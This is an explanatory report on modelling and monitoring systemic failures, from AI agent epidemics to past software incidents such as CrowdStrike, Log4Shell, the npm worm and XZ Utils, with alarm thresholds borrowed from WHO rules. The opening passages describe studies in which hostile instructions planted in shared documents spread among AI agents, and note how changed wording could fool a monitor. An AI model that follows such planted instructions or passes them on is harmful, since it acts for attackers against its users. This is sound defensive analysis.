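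Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and several models resisted the most harmful ideas. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited". The ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems lost its argument about rights, but the agents kept passing on a message. A monitor that searched only for the original wording could wrongly indicate that the spread had ended.

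Evidence from agents in public use is more limited. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. Discussions with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies, but agents seldom escalated and tended to disengage. This looks like influence that fades quickly, although a divisive topic could also provoke hostility throughout a discussion without any agent affecting another.

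### A direct measurement and a projection

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring R directly. It simulated personal assistants that never communicate directly but read documents the others wrote, some of which carried hostile instructions. In groups of 30, the instructions reached 60% to 100% of assistants, depending on the model. Early on, each affected assistant affected 1.3 to 2.1 others, but R fell below 1 as unaffected assistants became scarce.

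The spread was very uneven. About 53% of affected assistants affected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Limited exposure restricted the spread more than resistance did. When unaffected assistants read an affected document, they adopted its instructions 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of their reading involved such documents. The researchers designed the groups and refined the attack for each model, so these figures do not estimate how often such chains would start or grow in real offices.

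*AgentWorm* (2026) estimates a far higher R, 21 to 32, for another kind of attack. It measured how often the attack succeeded but assumed that in each cycle an agent has five contacts and only 5% of affected agents are cleaned up. Other assumptions in the same formula give a very different R.

| Contacts per cycle | Affected agents cleaned up per cycle | R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% (the paper's assumption) | 21 to 32 |
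| 5 | 50% | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 to 0.9 |

With the same measured success rates, the attack could spread explosively or die out. A monitor given a reported value of R should therefore check which of its factors were measured.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A faulty software update can reach every customer at once, directly from the supplier. Customers do not infect one another, so R does not apply. The reports may still look like an epidemic if the supplier releases the update in stages. If 1% of customers receive it on Monday, another 2% on Tuesday and another 4% on Wednesday, new failures will double every day as though each had caused two more. An investigator can check for this by comparing the failure dates with the release schedule.

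Operators can also reset thousands of agents in minutes, whereas no health service can cure a whole population at once. This can greatly shorten the time until correction, but a reset agent has no lasting immunity, and shared files may expose it again. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 cases traced back to it. The paper argues that resetting assistants would not end such an outbreak. Operators would also need to remove the documents.

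Contact tracing depends on knowing who met whom, but developers may not know all the ways agents can communicate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and found that some supposedly separate tests could exchange information. With one tool's default settings, a program in one test environment could read a file from another. A different tool blocked this by giving each test its own network. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a complete record of agents' contacts. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents downloaded were designed to run in unconstrained environments.

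Finally, attackers can study a defence and change their approach. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers needed 4,002 development runs before the attack spread reliably on one of the models. Early on, they could have measured a low R and wrongly concluded that the model was safe. Defenders can also lower R quickly, for example by adding a warning to every agent's instructions. An estimate of R for a deliberate attack therefore goes out of date whenever either side changes something. No one is improving an accidental error, so its R may stay valid for longer if the agents and their contacts stay the same.

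### Choosing a model and collecting the data

| Kind of failure | Suitable model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's faulty update | No reproduction number; count the exposed users | Who received the update and when, and what share of them fail |
| An error that agents can pass back and forth | Reproduction number | Contacts, share of recipients that adopt the error, time until correction |
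| An error in a one-way workflow | Step-by-step tracing | How each agent changes the error it receives |
| Losses that organisations can absorb up to a point | Threshold cascade | Who depends on whom, how heavily, and the reserves or backups of each |
| Instructions that persist in shared files | Reproduction number that includes the files | Who reads each file and how long it stays in use |
| A deliberate attack that changes | Reproduction number, estimated again for each version | The same as for other spreading failures, with the version of the attack and the defences in place |

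Some failures spread in two stages, and each stage needs its own model. For example, a faulty update might break a hundred hospital schedulers at once, and their false bed counts might then mislead ambulance services. Modeling the first stage requires a list of the supplier's customers, and modeling the second requires a record of who received the counts.

That record should include the ambulance services that received a false count and ignored it. If a monitor knows of 12 services that received one, six of which acted on it, adoption appears to be 50%. If another 48 received and ignored it, the true figure is 10%. Each hospital would then have many more contacts than the monitor thought, and cutting those links would matter more than making the remaining services more sceptical.

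## How earlier software failures spread or stayed contained

Ordinary software has failed by each of the routes described so far, and companies and official inquiries have published detailed accounts of the largest cases. A monitor can learn from these accounts what each kind of failure looked like at first and how long people took to find out how far it reached.

### A faulty update sent to everyone at once

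On 19 July 2024, Windows computers at hospitals, airlines and many other organisations crashed and then kept restarting. By Microsoft's count, reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the failure hit about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices. A fault in Windows itself, though a natural suspicion, would probably have hit many more. The crash records also contained the name of a file belonging to Falcon, a security program made by CrowdStrike.

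Falcon regularly receives small updates that describe new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. During those 78 minutes, about 109,000 computers crashed per minute on average.

The underlying fault was nearly five months old. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a February version of Falcon that expected some updates to use 21 pieces of information but supplied only 20. The first four such updates, in March and April, and CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never looked it up. One of the July updates required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing piece and crashed Windows. The four earlier successes were weak evidence that the July one would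 be safe, because none of them had used the faulty part.

CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller updates, including the faulty one, bypassed both protections. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to 1% of the same computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these smaller updates in stages and given customers more control over them.

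Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not repair computers that were already stuck. The number of Windows computers running Falcon took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its earlier level, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

### A flaw in a shared library

Log4Shell was reported before it was known to have caused any harm. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record their own activity. An attacker could run any code on a computer by getting certain text into those records, for example by typing that text as a user name on a website that recorded failed logins.

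The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, found that Log4j's volunteer developers had accepted the flawed feature in 2013. Apache posted a draft repair on 6 December 2021, and details of the flaw appeared on the Chinese service WeChat on 9 December. Someone may have worked out the flaw from the draft, though the Board could not confirm this. Apache released the finished repair on 10 December.

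The danger was clear by then, but nobody knew where all the copies of Log4j were. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, and Apache had no list of users. Organisations had to search their own systems and wait for their suppliers to do the same. The Board consulted users of software bills of materials, which list a product's components and are meant to make this search easier. None of them had found Log4j with one, partly because the lists lacked version information. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, started a public list of affected products on 13 December. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

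Counts of attacks were also hard to interpret. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. Some came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems, and defenders had trouble telling the researchers from criminals. When the Board finished its review in 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure and had found less exploitation than many experts predicted. The original alarm may still have been justified, because security staff around the world had worked through weekends and holidays to repair their systems, and many organisations never recorded whether anyone had attacked them.

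At a security conference in 2016, two researchers showed how attackers could run their own code through the Java feature that Log4j used. A monitor who had then checked which popular libraries used that feature might have found the Log4j flaw five years sooner.

### A worm that copied itself

npm is a public registry of JavaScript code that programmers reuse in their own work. It held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025). On 16 September 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a worm had infected at least 187 of them, briefly including some from CrowdStrike.

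When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm stole passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* explains that the worm then used stolen npm keys to spread. If a key allowed its owner to publish packages, the worm could add itself to those packages and reach whoever installed them next.

The infected packages came from many programmers, so looking for a common supplier would not have explained the cluster. The worm's behaviour was a better clue. It posted the stolen secrets in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with "Shai-Hulud" in its name. Anyone could find victims by searching for that name, but few failures leave a marker that is so easy to search for.

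The size of the outbreak was less clear. Cyber Daily quoted a CISA alert of 23 September that put the number of compromised packages at over 500, compared with the earlier figure of 187. *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives a total of 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. One package can have several versions, so much of the apparent growth may come from counting versions as packages.

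GitHub, which runs npm, removed the compromised packages and blocked uploads that showed signs of the worm. Both measures lowered the worm's reproduction number by giving it fewer chances to spread. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) recommended stronger login checks for developers so that keys would be harder to steal and misuse.

A second version appeared in November 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count of 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. This version could also destroy a user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. An organisation that blocked both might therefore have triggered the damage, although the evidence does not show how often this happened. Isolating an infected system is usually sensible, but someone should first check what the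 infection does when the system is cut off.

The number of infected packages is a poor measure of exposure. A separate phishing attack in 2025 put malware into only 18 npm packages, but these had over 2.5 billion weekly downloads, about 125 times the total for the 796 packages in the worm's second wave.

### A common supplier that failed

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia, the most popular region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), and Amazon's own music and video streaming also failed. Someone watching only the apps would have seen unrelated products fail on the same night, but a record of where each company rented its computing would have suggested the connection.

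AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the outage to unlucky timing. Two copies of a program were updating the database's entry in the internet's address system. One ran late and replaced the new entry with an old one. The other then deleted the old entry as out of date, which left the database with no address. Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 a.m.

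The failure had already spread to other AWS services, some of which did not recover when the database did. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with many of its servers. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts took so long that they expired and joined the queue again. Engineers had no prepared procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the system. A backlog then left new machines without working network connections, so automatic checks marked them as faulty and took usable equipment out of service. AWS dates the end of the disruption to 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after customers could reach the database again, so a monitor who closed the case when the first fault was fixed would have missed most of the outage.

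The outage also affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift check their logins in Northern Virginia. The outage prevented customers from opening support cases for nearly three hours. Anyone judging its severity by the number of new support cases would have seen that number fall when the trouble began.

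Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and companies with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, although updates to those copies arrived late. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide while it prepared a repair, including in regions where nothing had gone wrong. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* records that the same database service had failed in the same region in September 2015 and disrupted other services. Monitors can therefore use an old incident report as a first list of what depends on a service.

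### A slow login that exposed a backdoor

In early 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to computers running a development version of the Linux system Debian were using too much processing power. A rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's own copy of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, and sent Debian a preliminary report.

Further checks traced the problem, which had looked like one distributor's mistake, to the project that produces XZ Utils. On 29 March, Freund (2024) revealed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had hidden malicious code in the project's official releases, probably to give an attacker access to other people's computers. The code threatened every Linux system that adopted those releases.

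The connection was hard to see because the login program does not use XZ Utils directly. Debian and several other Linux distributors had modified the login program to work with another component that does use it. The malicious code also stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Its first version had caused errors and crashes, and the next version was meant to fix them, so some early symptoms were disappearing.

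Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two malicious releases to late February and 9 March. A month after the first, few Linux systems had adopted either release, and most of those that had were test versions. Slow adoption limited the code's spread long enough for one person to find it.

No law or register that applies only after harm has occurred would have covered this case. But slow logins are common and most have ordinary causes, so nobody could investigate them all this thoroughly. This delay was easier to investigate than most because Freund could reproduce it and compare login times with and without the new version.

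### Why most faulty packages harm few people

These five cases are exceptions, since few packages can affect many others. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018. The average package depended directly on only about three others, but once the packages those needed were included, installing it meant trusting 79 packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions.

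The number of packages that depended on a given package varied widely. Only about 24,500 packages, or 3.6%, had at least ten others depending on them directly or indirectly, so a fault in a package picked at random would reach fewer than ten others 96% of the time. The five most influential packages each had more than 130,000 such dependents. Influence was also uneven among maintainers, 391 of whom could each affect over 10,000 packages. Just 20 maintainers could together affect more than half of the registry.

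Dependencies are similarly concentrated in other registries. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports that fewer than 30% of packages have any others depending on them, and that under 17% of those account for more than 80% of dependencies. On these figures, about 5% of all packages account for most dependencies. A monitor could list these packages in advance and look closely at even minor faults in them.

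Popularity alone is not enough to choose that list. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) argues that a package's importance depends on its place in the whole network. In 2016, the removal of left-pad, a tiny package that did one simple job, made a large share of npm's packages unavailable.

Newer measurements show that indirect dependence is still common but don't establish a trend. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) reports an average of 84 dependencies for npm projects, 80 for Java and 10 for Python. The sample had only 50 popular projects per registry, and the npm figure includes tools used only during development, which Zimmermann and colleagues mostly left out.

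*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.08 million npm packages and found that 232,836 of them (21.6%) had a known security flaw somewhere among their dependencies. Just 23 flaws accounted for half of the cases. Having such a flaw does not mean that a program ever uses the faulty code or that an attacker can reach it, and far fewer serious incidents have been reported than there are affected packages.

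These studies all count packages, not users. A package that no other package depends on may still run in a hospital. The figures suggest where a fault could spread through shared code, but a monitor still needs to find out who uses the finished products.

### The trouble with learning from famous failures

Famous failures are the easiest to study because the affected companies publish the most about them. AWS, for example, promises a public review only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. Someone who reads only these reviews will learn what large failures have in common, but not whether small ones share those features.

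The age of a software flaw is a poor guide to how far its effects will spread, because flaws commonly stay hidden for years. Robinson and colleagues found that npm packages take almost five years on average to get a repair after the first faulty version appears. The eight years that the Log4j flaw went unnoticed were therefore not in themselves a sign of exceptional danger.

Suppose 1,000 serious faults are discovered in a year and ten of them cause famous failures. An investigator finds that all ten had been hidden for years. If 900 of the other 990 had been hidden for years too, the chance that a long-hidden fault causes a famous failure is 10 in 910, or 1.1%, hardly more than the 1% for all serious faults.

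To learn which features are useful warnings, a monitor should also record a random sample of faults that had no serious consequences. The records should contain what people knew on the first day, before the outcome could influence the description. The XZ Utils backdoor is useful partly because people contained it early, but its fame makes it unrepresentative of contained failures.

### What to ask on the first day

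The five cases looked very different at the start, and people discovered their reach in different ways.

| Case | First sign | When people knew the reach | What revealed it | What it took to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Windows crashes in many organisations | Within days | Crash records and Microsoft's count | Withdrawal in 78 minutes, then about ten days of recovery |
| Log4Shell | An engineer's email, with no known harm | Never completely | Each organisation's search of its own systems | An upgrade by every user; some copies may stay vulnerable for a decade |
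| npm worm | Infected packages from many programmers | About a week, with conflicting counts | Stolen secrets posted under one name | Removal of packages and replacement of stolen keys |
| Amazon | Failed connections to one database service | Over several hours | Engineers' tracing of dependent services | Under three hours for the database, over 14 for the rest |
| XZ Utils | Logins half a second slower | About a month after release | One engineer's tracing of the delay | Replacement of two versions that few systems had adopted |

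A monitor can ask four questions about a failed component before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

**Who else runs this component?** CrowdStrike and Amazon could check their customer records, but Apache had no such records for Log4j. The answer should include indirect users, such as the Linux distributors whose login programs depended on XZ Utils through another component. If nobody can answer, the monitor should treat the failure's reach as unknown, because a short list of known users may only mean that few people have looked.

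An automatic update that goes to everyone at once can cause most of its harm before the first report arrives. Gradual release gives people time to notice a problem, as happened with XZ Utils. The monitor needs to ask how every kind of update is released, since CrowdStrike had a cautious process for one kind and none for another. It also helps to know when the last change went out and who has yet to receive it.

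To judge whether a failure can copy itself, the monitor should check what the failed system can write to, publish or send, and whose keys it holds. The npm worm spread because programmers' computers often stored keys that allowed changes to packages other people installed. A component without such access may still overload connected systems, as Amazon's database did, so the monitor should also check which services stop working when this one does.

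**Can someone reverse the failure remotely?** Reversing it means both stopping new harm and repairing the harm already done. Amazon could restore an address centrally but had to recover the dependent services one at a time. With Log4j, nobody could stop new harm or repair existing harm centrally. The harder a failure is to reverse remotely, the more important it is to act before it reaches anyone else.

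The answers describe how far a failure could spread, so they are useful even when only one organisation has reported a problem. In the invented hospital and bank cases, calling each product's supplier could establish whether the two products share a model and who else received its latest change, but not whether the change caused either failure.

### Where AI services resemble these cases, and where they differ

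A company that rents access to a language model depends on its supplier much as Signal depended on Amazon. If the service goes down, so do the products built on it. A model that anyone can download is closer to Log4j, because its developer may not know who has a copy or who has modified it. AI agents that hold passwords and can change shared files have some of the access the npm worm needed to spread.

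One difference is that a supplier can change a rented model without the customer installing anything, so the hospital's own records might show no update before the double booking. The tools that agents use can also change without the customer noticing. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined servers that connect agents to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The registry for these servers does not keep versions of the tool definitions, which set out what each tool does and how to use it. An agent could therefore behave differently from one day to the next even though its model, instructions and tool names stay the same.

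Central control also makes some repairs easier. If the supplier has kept the old model, it can switch all its customers back remotely, which CrowdStrike could not do for machines stuck restarting. But switching back does not undo what the newer model did, so somebody still has to find the patients whose appointments the scheduler cancelled.

AI faults can also be much harder to notice than crashes. Suppose a new version of a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, and 1,000 customers each send it 100 requests a day. Together, the customers would receive about ten harmful answers a day, but a typical customer would see one only about every 100 days and would probably regard it as an isolated mistake.

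Gradual release works less well against such a fault. If the supplier tried the new version on ten of those customers for two days, there would be an 82% chance of no harmful answers, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty update would have been obvious on the first few computers. The trial of an AI model has to be longer or larger, or include tests of the kinds of request most likely to go wrong. Someone also has to recognise a wrong answer, which may be as fluent as a correct one.

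The number of suppliers matters too. Anyone can publish a package on npm, and nearly 200,000 people maintained packages there in 2018, whereas a few companies supply many of the most widely used AI models. A monitor could plausibly have a contact at each company and get answers to the first-day questions within hours. But one faulty change can reach a large share of users, and moving to a rival may not help if its model makes the same mistakes. During an outage, a rush of customers could also overload the rival, much as Amazon's recovering servers overloaded the system that managed them.

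## Deciding when to raise the alarm

The answers to the first-day questions show how far a failure could spread, but a monitor usually has to respond before anyone knows whether it is spreading. The right response depends on how likely the failure is to be systemic, and on how much harm would come from missing a systemic failure compared with raising a false alarm.

### Probability and cost

Suppose 2% of the clusters a monitor examines are systemic. A warning signal, such as a count above a set limit, goes off for 80% of the systemic clusters and 10% of the local ones. Out of 1,000 clusters, the 20 systemic ones produce 16 signals and the 980 local ones produce 98. A cluster that sets off the signal therefore has a 14% chance of being systemic (16 out of 114).

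About six in seven signals are false, but it can still be right to act on them. Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and let p be the chance that the cluster is systemic. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 20 × p, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is cheaper when

20 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

which is about 5%. The cost of a miss should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If half of that harm would happen anyway, the ratio falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%.

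| Changed assumption | Chance that the cluster is systemic | Threshold | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5% | Yes |
| 0.5% of clusters are systemic | 4% | 5% | No |
| 5% of clusters are systemic | 30% | 5% | Yes |
| Signal goes off for 50% of systemic clusters | 9% | 5% | Yes |
| Signal goes off for 40% of local clusters | 4% | 5% | No |
| A miss costs 5 times as much as a false alarm | 14% | 17% | No |
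| A miss costs 100 times as much | 14% | 1% | Yes |

Nobody can yet estimate what share of clusters of AI failures are systemic, or what share of the systemic ones a signal would detect. Both estimates require a large collection of past clusters that investigators have sorted into systemic and local. The harm from missing a systemic cluster is also mostly guesswork, because it depends on failures that have not happened.

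The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. A monitor can measure the share of all clusters that set off the signal without knowing which clusters are systemic. When nearly all clusters are local, that share (11.4% here) is close to the share of local clusters that set off the signal (10%). The monitor can also measure part of the burden of a false alarm, such as the hours organisations spend responding to it.

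A second signal may be enough to decide whether to raise the alarm, even if these estimates are rough. If it is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the chance rises from 14% to 57%. A second signal from the same news story as the first adds little.

### Five steps instead of one alarm

The 5% threshold applies to a single action that does a set amount of harm if it proves unnecessary. Asking a supplier a question does much less harm than switching off several hundred hospital schedulers, so it makes sense at a much lower probability. The illustrative ratios in the table below compare the harm each step could prevent with the harm of taking it unnecessarily.

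| Step | Cost if the failure is local | Ratio | Threshold | When to stand down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | A few hours of staff time | 200 | 0.5% | Records confirm a local explanation |
| Warn other users of the component | Extra checks, and less attention to later warnings | 50 | 2% | Users check for an agreed period and find no cases |
| Start a look-back search | Days of work at many organisations | 20 | 5% | A large enough sample has no more cases than a comparison group |
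| Restrict use | Loss of a useful service | 4 | 20% | A repair passes a test that used to reproduce the fault, or the restriction expires |
| Declare an emergency | Wide disruption and loss of public trust | 1 | 50% | New failures return to the baseline and normal staffing can handle them |

At 14%, the monitor would take the first three steps. Suppose the look-back search has a 90% chance of finding another case if the failure is systemic, and a 5% chance of finding a misleading one if it is local. Finding a case would raise the probability of a systemic failure to 75%, enough to restrict use. Finding none would lower it to just under 2%, and the monitor could report this to the users it had warned.

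The monitor need not take the steps in order. If a fault could kill someone tomorrow, the ratio for restricting use may be 100 instead of 4, so a 1% chance would be enough to justify restricting it. Some failures also spread too fast for any committee to respond in time. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends "circuit breakers" that automatically halt an AI system when it passes a preset risk limit. A mistaken halt does little harm if a person can lift it within minutes.

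Every step also needs someone able to carry it out. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. Warning likely targets of such tools, such as banks, may be more useful than trying to restrict their use.

### The WHO's four questions

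Health officials have used a simple escalation rule for years, and researchers have tested it. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, officials answer four questions about an unusual health event:

1. Is its public health impact serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

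If any two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Otherwise, according to the WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, officials should reassess "when more information becomes available". Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, according to *Global Public Health Security*. The WHO's Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency.

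Officials often disagree about which events require notification. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the responsible offices in 142 countries to judge ten invented events. Typically, 80% of countries agreed on the six events that most would notify, but only 55% agreed on the other four. Judged against an expert panel, the typical country would have correctly notified four out of five events that required it, but also two of the four that did not.

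In the same study, 64% of countries broke the two-of-four rule at least once. Following it strictly would have produced more unnecessary notifications without catching significantly more of the important events, so some of the rule-breaking was probably good judgement.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) describes a larger test that used real events. An investigator applied the questions to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's answers, then judged that 46 of the events had turned out to be of international concern. The rule flagged 44 of those 46, but also 80 of the other 129. The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgements 81% of the time on international spread, but only 58% on unusualness and 50% on seriousness.

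About 35% of the events flagged in the study were of real concern, but an AI monitor should not expect the same rate, because more than a quarter of all events in the study were of real concern. If only 2% were, about 3% of the events flagged by an equally accurate rule would be of real concern. That would justify asking a supplier a few questions, and perhaps warning users, but not imposing a restriction.

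### One emergency level or several

Until 2025, the WHO Director-General had no intermediate level of alert between declaring an international emergency and not declaring one. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) criticised this "rigid binary nature" and noted that the Director-General had asked for an intermediate level when declaring the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. The law professors Gian Luca Burci and Lawrence Gostin also favoured such a level during the monkeypox outbreak, according to Devex's *What is a public health emergency?*.

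Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues argue in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)* that adding alert levels could make matters worse. The US colour-coded terrorism alert spent its last five years at yellow and never reached green, and the public grew cynical. During Somalia's 2011 famine, a five-phase scale made the crisis seem normal, and action was delayed until the highest phase. Wenham and colleagues think the real problem is that governments often ignore emergency declarations, and that adding another colour would not change this.

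Amendments in force since September 2025 added a level above the existing one. This new level, a "pandemic emergency", is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and that needs rapid international action. Countries rejected a proposal for a lower "early action alert", which would have given critics the intermediate level they wanted. Eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the amendments, some only until their parliaments approve them.

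The WHO used the new rules in May 2026 for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), it declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. A review in August reached the same conclusion, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

That May, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship led to no emergency declaration, unlike the Ebola outbreak, although hantavirus had killed 27% of known cases, close to Ebola's 33%. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to how easily Ebola spreads between people, along with weak local health services and the political weight of past epidemics. Similarly, an AI monitor should give more weight to evidence that a failure can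 spread than to the severity of the first few cases.

The objection to traffic lights applies most strongly to levels that aren't tied to an action. A hospital can't act on a colour that just means "be more alert". Each of the five steps above is an action, so moving from one to the next changes what somebody does.

### A version for AI

An AI monitoring body could use a similar instrument to choose which new reports its duty officer must examine within 24 hours. The AI version should define every term, because the answers about seriousness and unusualness were the least accurate in the study of past events, and the health offices that judged invented events often disagreed about the risk of international spread.

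| Question | Answer yes if |
|---|---|
| Could it cause serious harm? | The same fault could kill or injure someone, or stop an essential service, at any known user |
| Is it unusual? | The count exceeds the alarm limit after correction for use, or the register has no earlier failure of this kind |
| Could it reach other organisations? | The suspected component has other users, or other organisations act on the system's output |
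| Do others need to act? | The affected organisation and its supplier cannot stop the failure by themselves |

If at least two answers are yes, the report goes to the duty officer. The last question, about whether outside help is needed, replaces the one about travel and trade. After the West African Ebola epidemic, *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argued that a need for outside help should be a primary condition for an emergency. If nobody knows whether a failure could reach others, the monitor asks the supplier. If the supplier hasn't replied within two days, the monitor counts the answer as yes.

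A report goes to the duty officer, whatever the other answers are, if there is proof that a fault has spread from one organisation to another, or if the same specific fault appears at two organisations that have no dealings with each other.

In the first invented case, a city's AI system wrongly stops benefit payments to 30,000 people. The harm is serious and the number of people affected is unusual, so the duty officer receives the report. But the city wrote the eligibility rules, no other organisation uses them, and the city can restore the payments. The officer asks for the change log, finds that a clerk loaded last year's income limits, and closes the case that afternoon.

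The instrument therefore gave a false alarm, though responding to it took little effort. Large local failures will often produce a yes to the first two questions. To keep them from triggering responses that take much more effort, the monitor could require a yes to one of the last two before going beyond the first step.

In the second case, a veterinary clinic's AI translation tool drops the word "not" from a medicine's instructions, and the pet's owner notices. The supplier says that other companies use the tool, but only for emails and product descriptions. The register already contains many translation errors, and the clinic can stop using the tool. Only one answer is yes, so the report stays in the register and goes no further.

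Three weeks later, a shipping company in another country, which has never dealt with the clinic, reports that the same version of the tool dropped a "not" from a chemical safety sheet. Because the faults match, both reports go to the duty officer, who warns the tool's other users and starts a look-back search. The match could be found only because the register had kept the clinic's report, even though it had not met the threshold.

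### One case or a rising count

A trigger based on counts would not have flagged the missing word, since two translation errors in three weeks are well within the usual range. But a close match between failures can be much stronger evidence than a high count. Suppose a systemic fault has a 50% chance of appearing at a second, unconnected organisation within a month, and an unrelated failure has a 0.2% chance of looking the same. If 2% of failures are systemic, a match raises the chance that a failure is systemic to 84%, compared with 14% for the count-based signal at the start of this section.

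The match has to be specific, though. Chatbots from many companies invent facts, so two reports of invented facts are almost no evidence of a new fault. The evidence from a single case also depends heavily on how well it was investigated, because one wrong version number can create a false match. Before restricting use, the monitor should have someone else confirm the evidence.

Counts remain useful for harms that look unremarkable one at a time, such as a small rise in scheduling errors across many hospitals. They also require no explanation of the fault, but they depend on steady reporting. A monitor can use both kinds of trigger, asking questions in response to counts and issuing warnings in response to confirmed matches.

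### Alarm fatigue

If six in seven warnings are false, people may stop reading them. If only half of the warned organisations still respond, each warning prevents about half as much harm, so the monitor needs stronger evidence to justify the next one. Edelstein and colleagues consider many false alarms tolerable while countries send few notifications, but expect them to become a problem if the volume grows.

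The best remedy is probably to send each warning to fewer organisations. With the signal described earlier, a monitor that sees 100 clusters a year and covers 10,000 organisations would issue about 11 warnings a year. If every warning went to everyone, each organisation would receive all 11, most of them irrelevant. If each warning went only to the 300 organisations that use the suspect component, a typical organisation would receive about one every three years.

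Identifying whom to warn requires the supplier's customer list or a map of who uses which systems. The warning should tell recipients what to check and when it expires. According to Wenham and colleagues, the US government dropped its colour-coded alerts partly because they were too broad for anyone to act on.

### Pressure from companies

A company may press a monitor to stay silent, and the monitor often needs that company's data. The WHO has the same problem with governments. Wenham and colleagues report that countries have pressed the WHO not to declare emergencies on their territory, and that its leaders have hesitated for fear of seeming to overreact. Pressure can also come from inside an organisation. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 national offices and found that 40%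 needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before notifying the WHO, and 28% worried that early contact would attract unnecessary media attention.

Companies have a fair claim to be heard, because they know their systems best and a mistaken warning can drive away customers. The health regulations require the Director-General to consult the affected country, but the country has no veto. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes to an expert committee. An AI monitor could likewise give a company a day or two to correct factual errors, while starting any urgent steps immediately.

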